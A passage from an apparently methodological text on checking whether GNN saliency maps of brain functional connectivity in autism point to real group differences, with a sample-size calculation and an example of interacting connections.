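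Testing the connections in different people is better still. Researchers could take the top 20 connections from one dataset and compare them between patients and controls in another, adjusting for site, movement, age and sex. A pure suppressor should show no difference. Dong and colleagues made a similar comparison using SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, on a non-GNN network. Two of the three highest-scoring functional connections differed significantly between autistic people and controls.

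However, they used the same dataset and compared only people whom the network had classified correctly. This selection makes differences more likely, because patients whose connections push the output towards autism are more likely to be classified correctly and therefore included. Even a connection unrelated to autism could appear to differ.

Narrowing the search reduces the number of people a study needs. Suppose a connection differs by 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it. If they test all 6,670 connections in a 116-region atlas and divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, they need about 630 people per group. If they test only 20 connections, they need about 330 per group.

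Researchers could get the same benefit without a neural network. They could rank the connections in the first dataset by how much they differ between patients and controls, then test the top 20 in the second. This ranking favours connections that differ over suppressors. For this purpose, a saliency map is worth the extra trouble only if it finds real differences that the ranking misses.

A faithful map could show what differs in patients' brains when a disorder affects a combination of connections. Suppose that in patients, two connections are either both strong or both weak, while in controls one is strong and the other weak. Each connection can then have the same average in both groups, so comparing the groups one connection at a time finds nothing. A GNN could learn the combination, and a faithful map could highlight both connections. The follow-up study would have to test them together,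 because testing them separately would lead researchers to wrongly dismiss both as suppressors.
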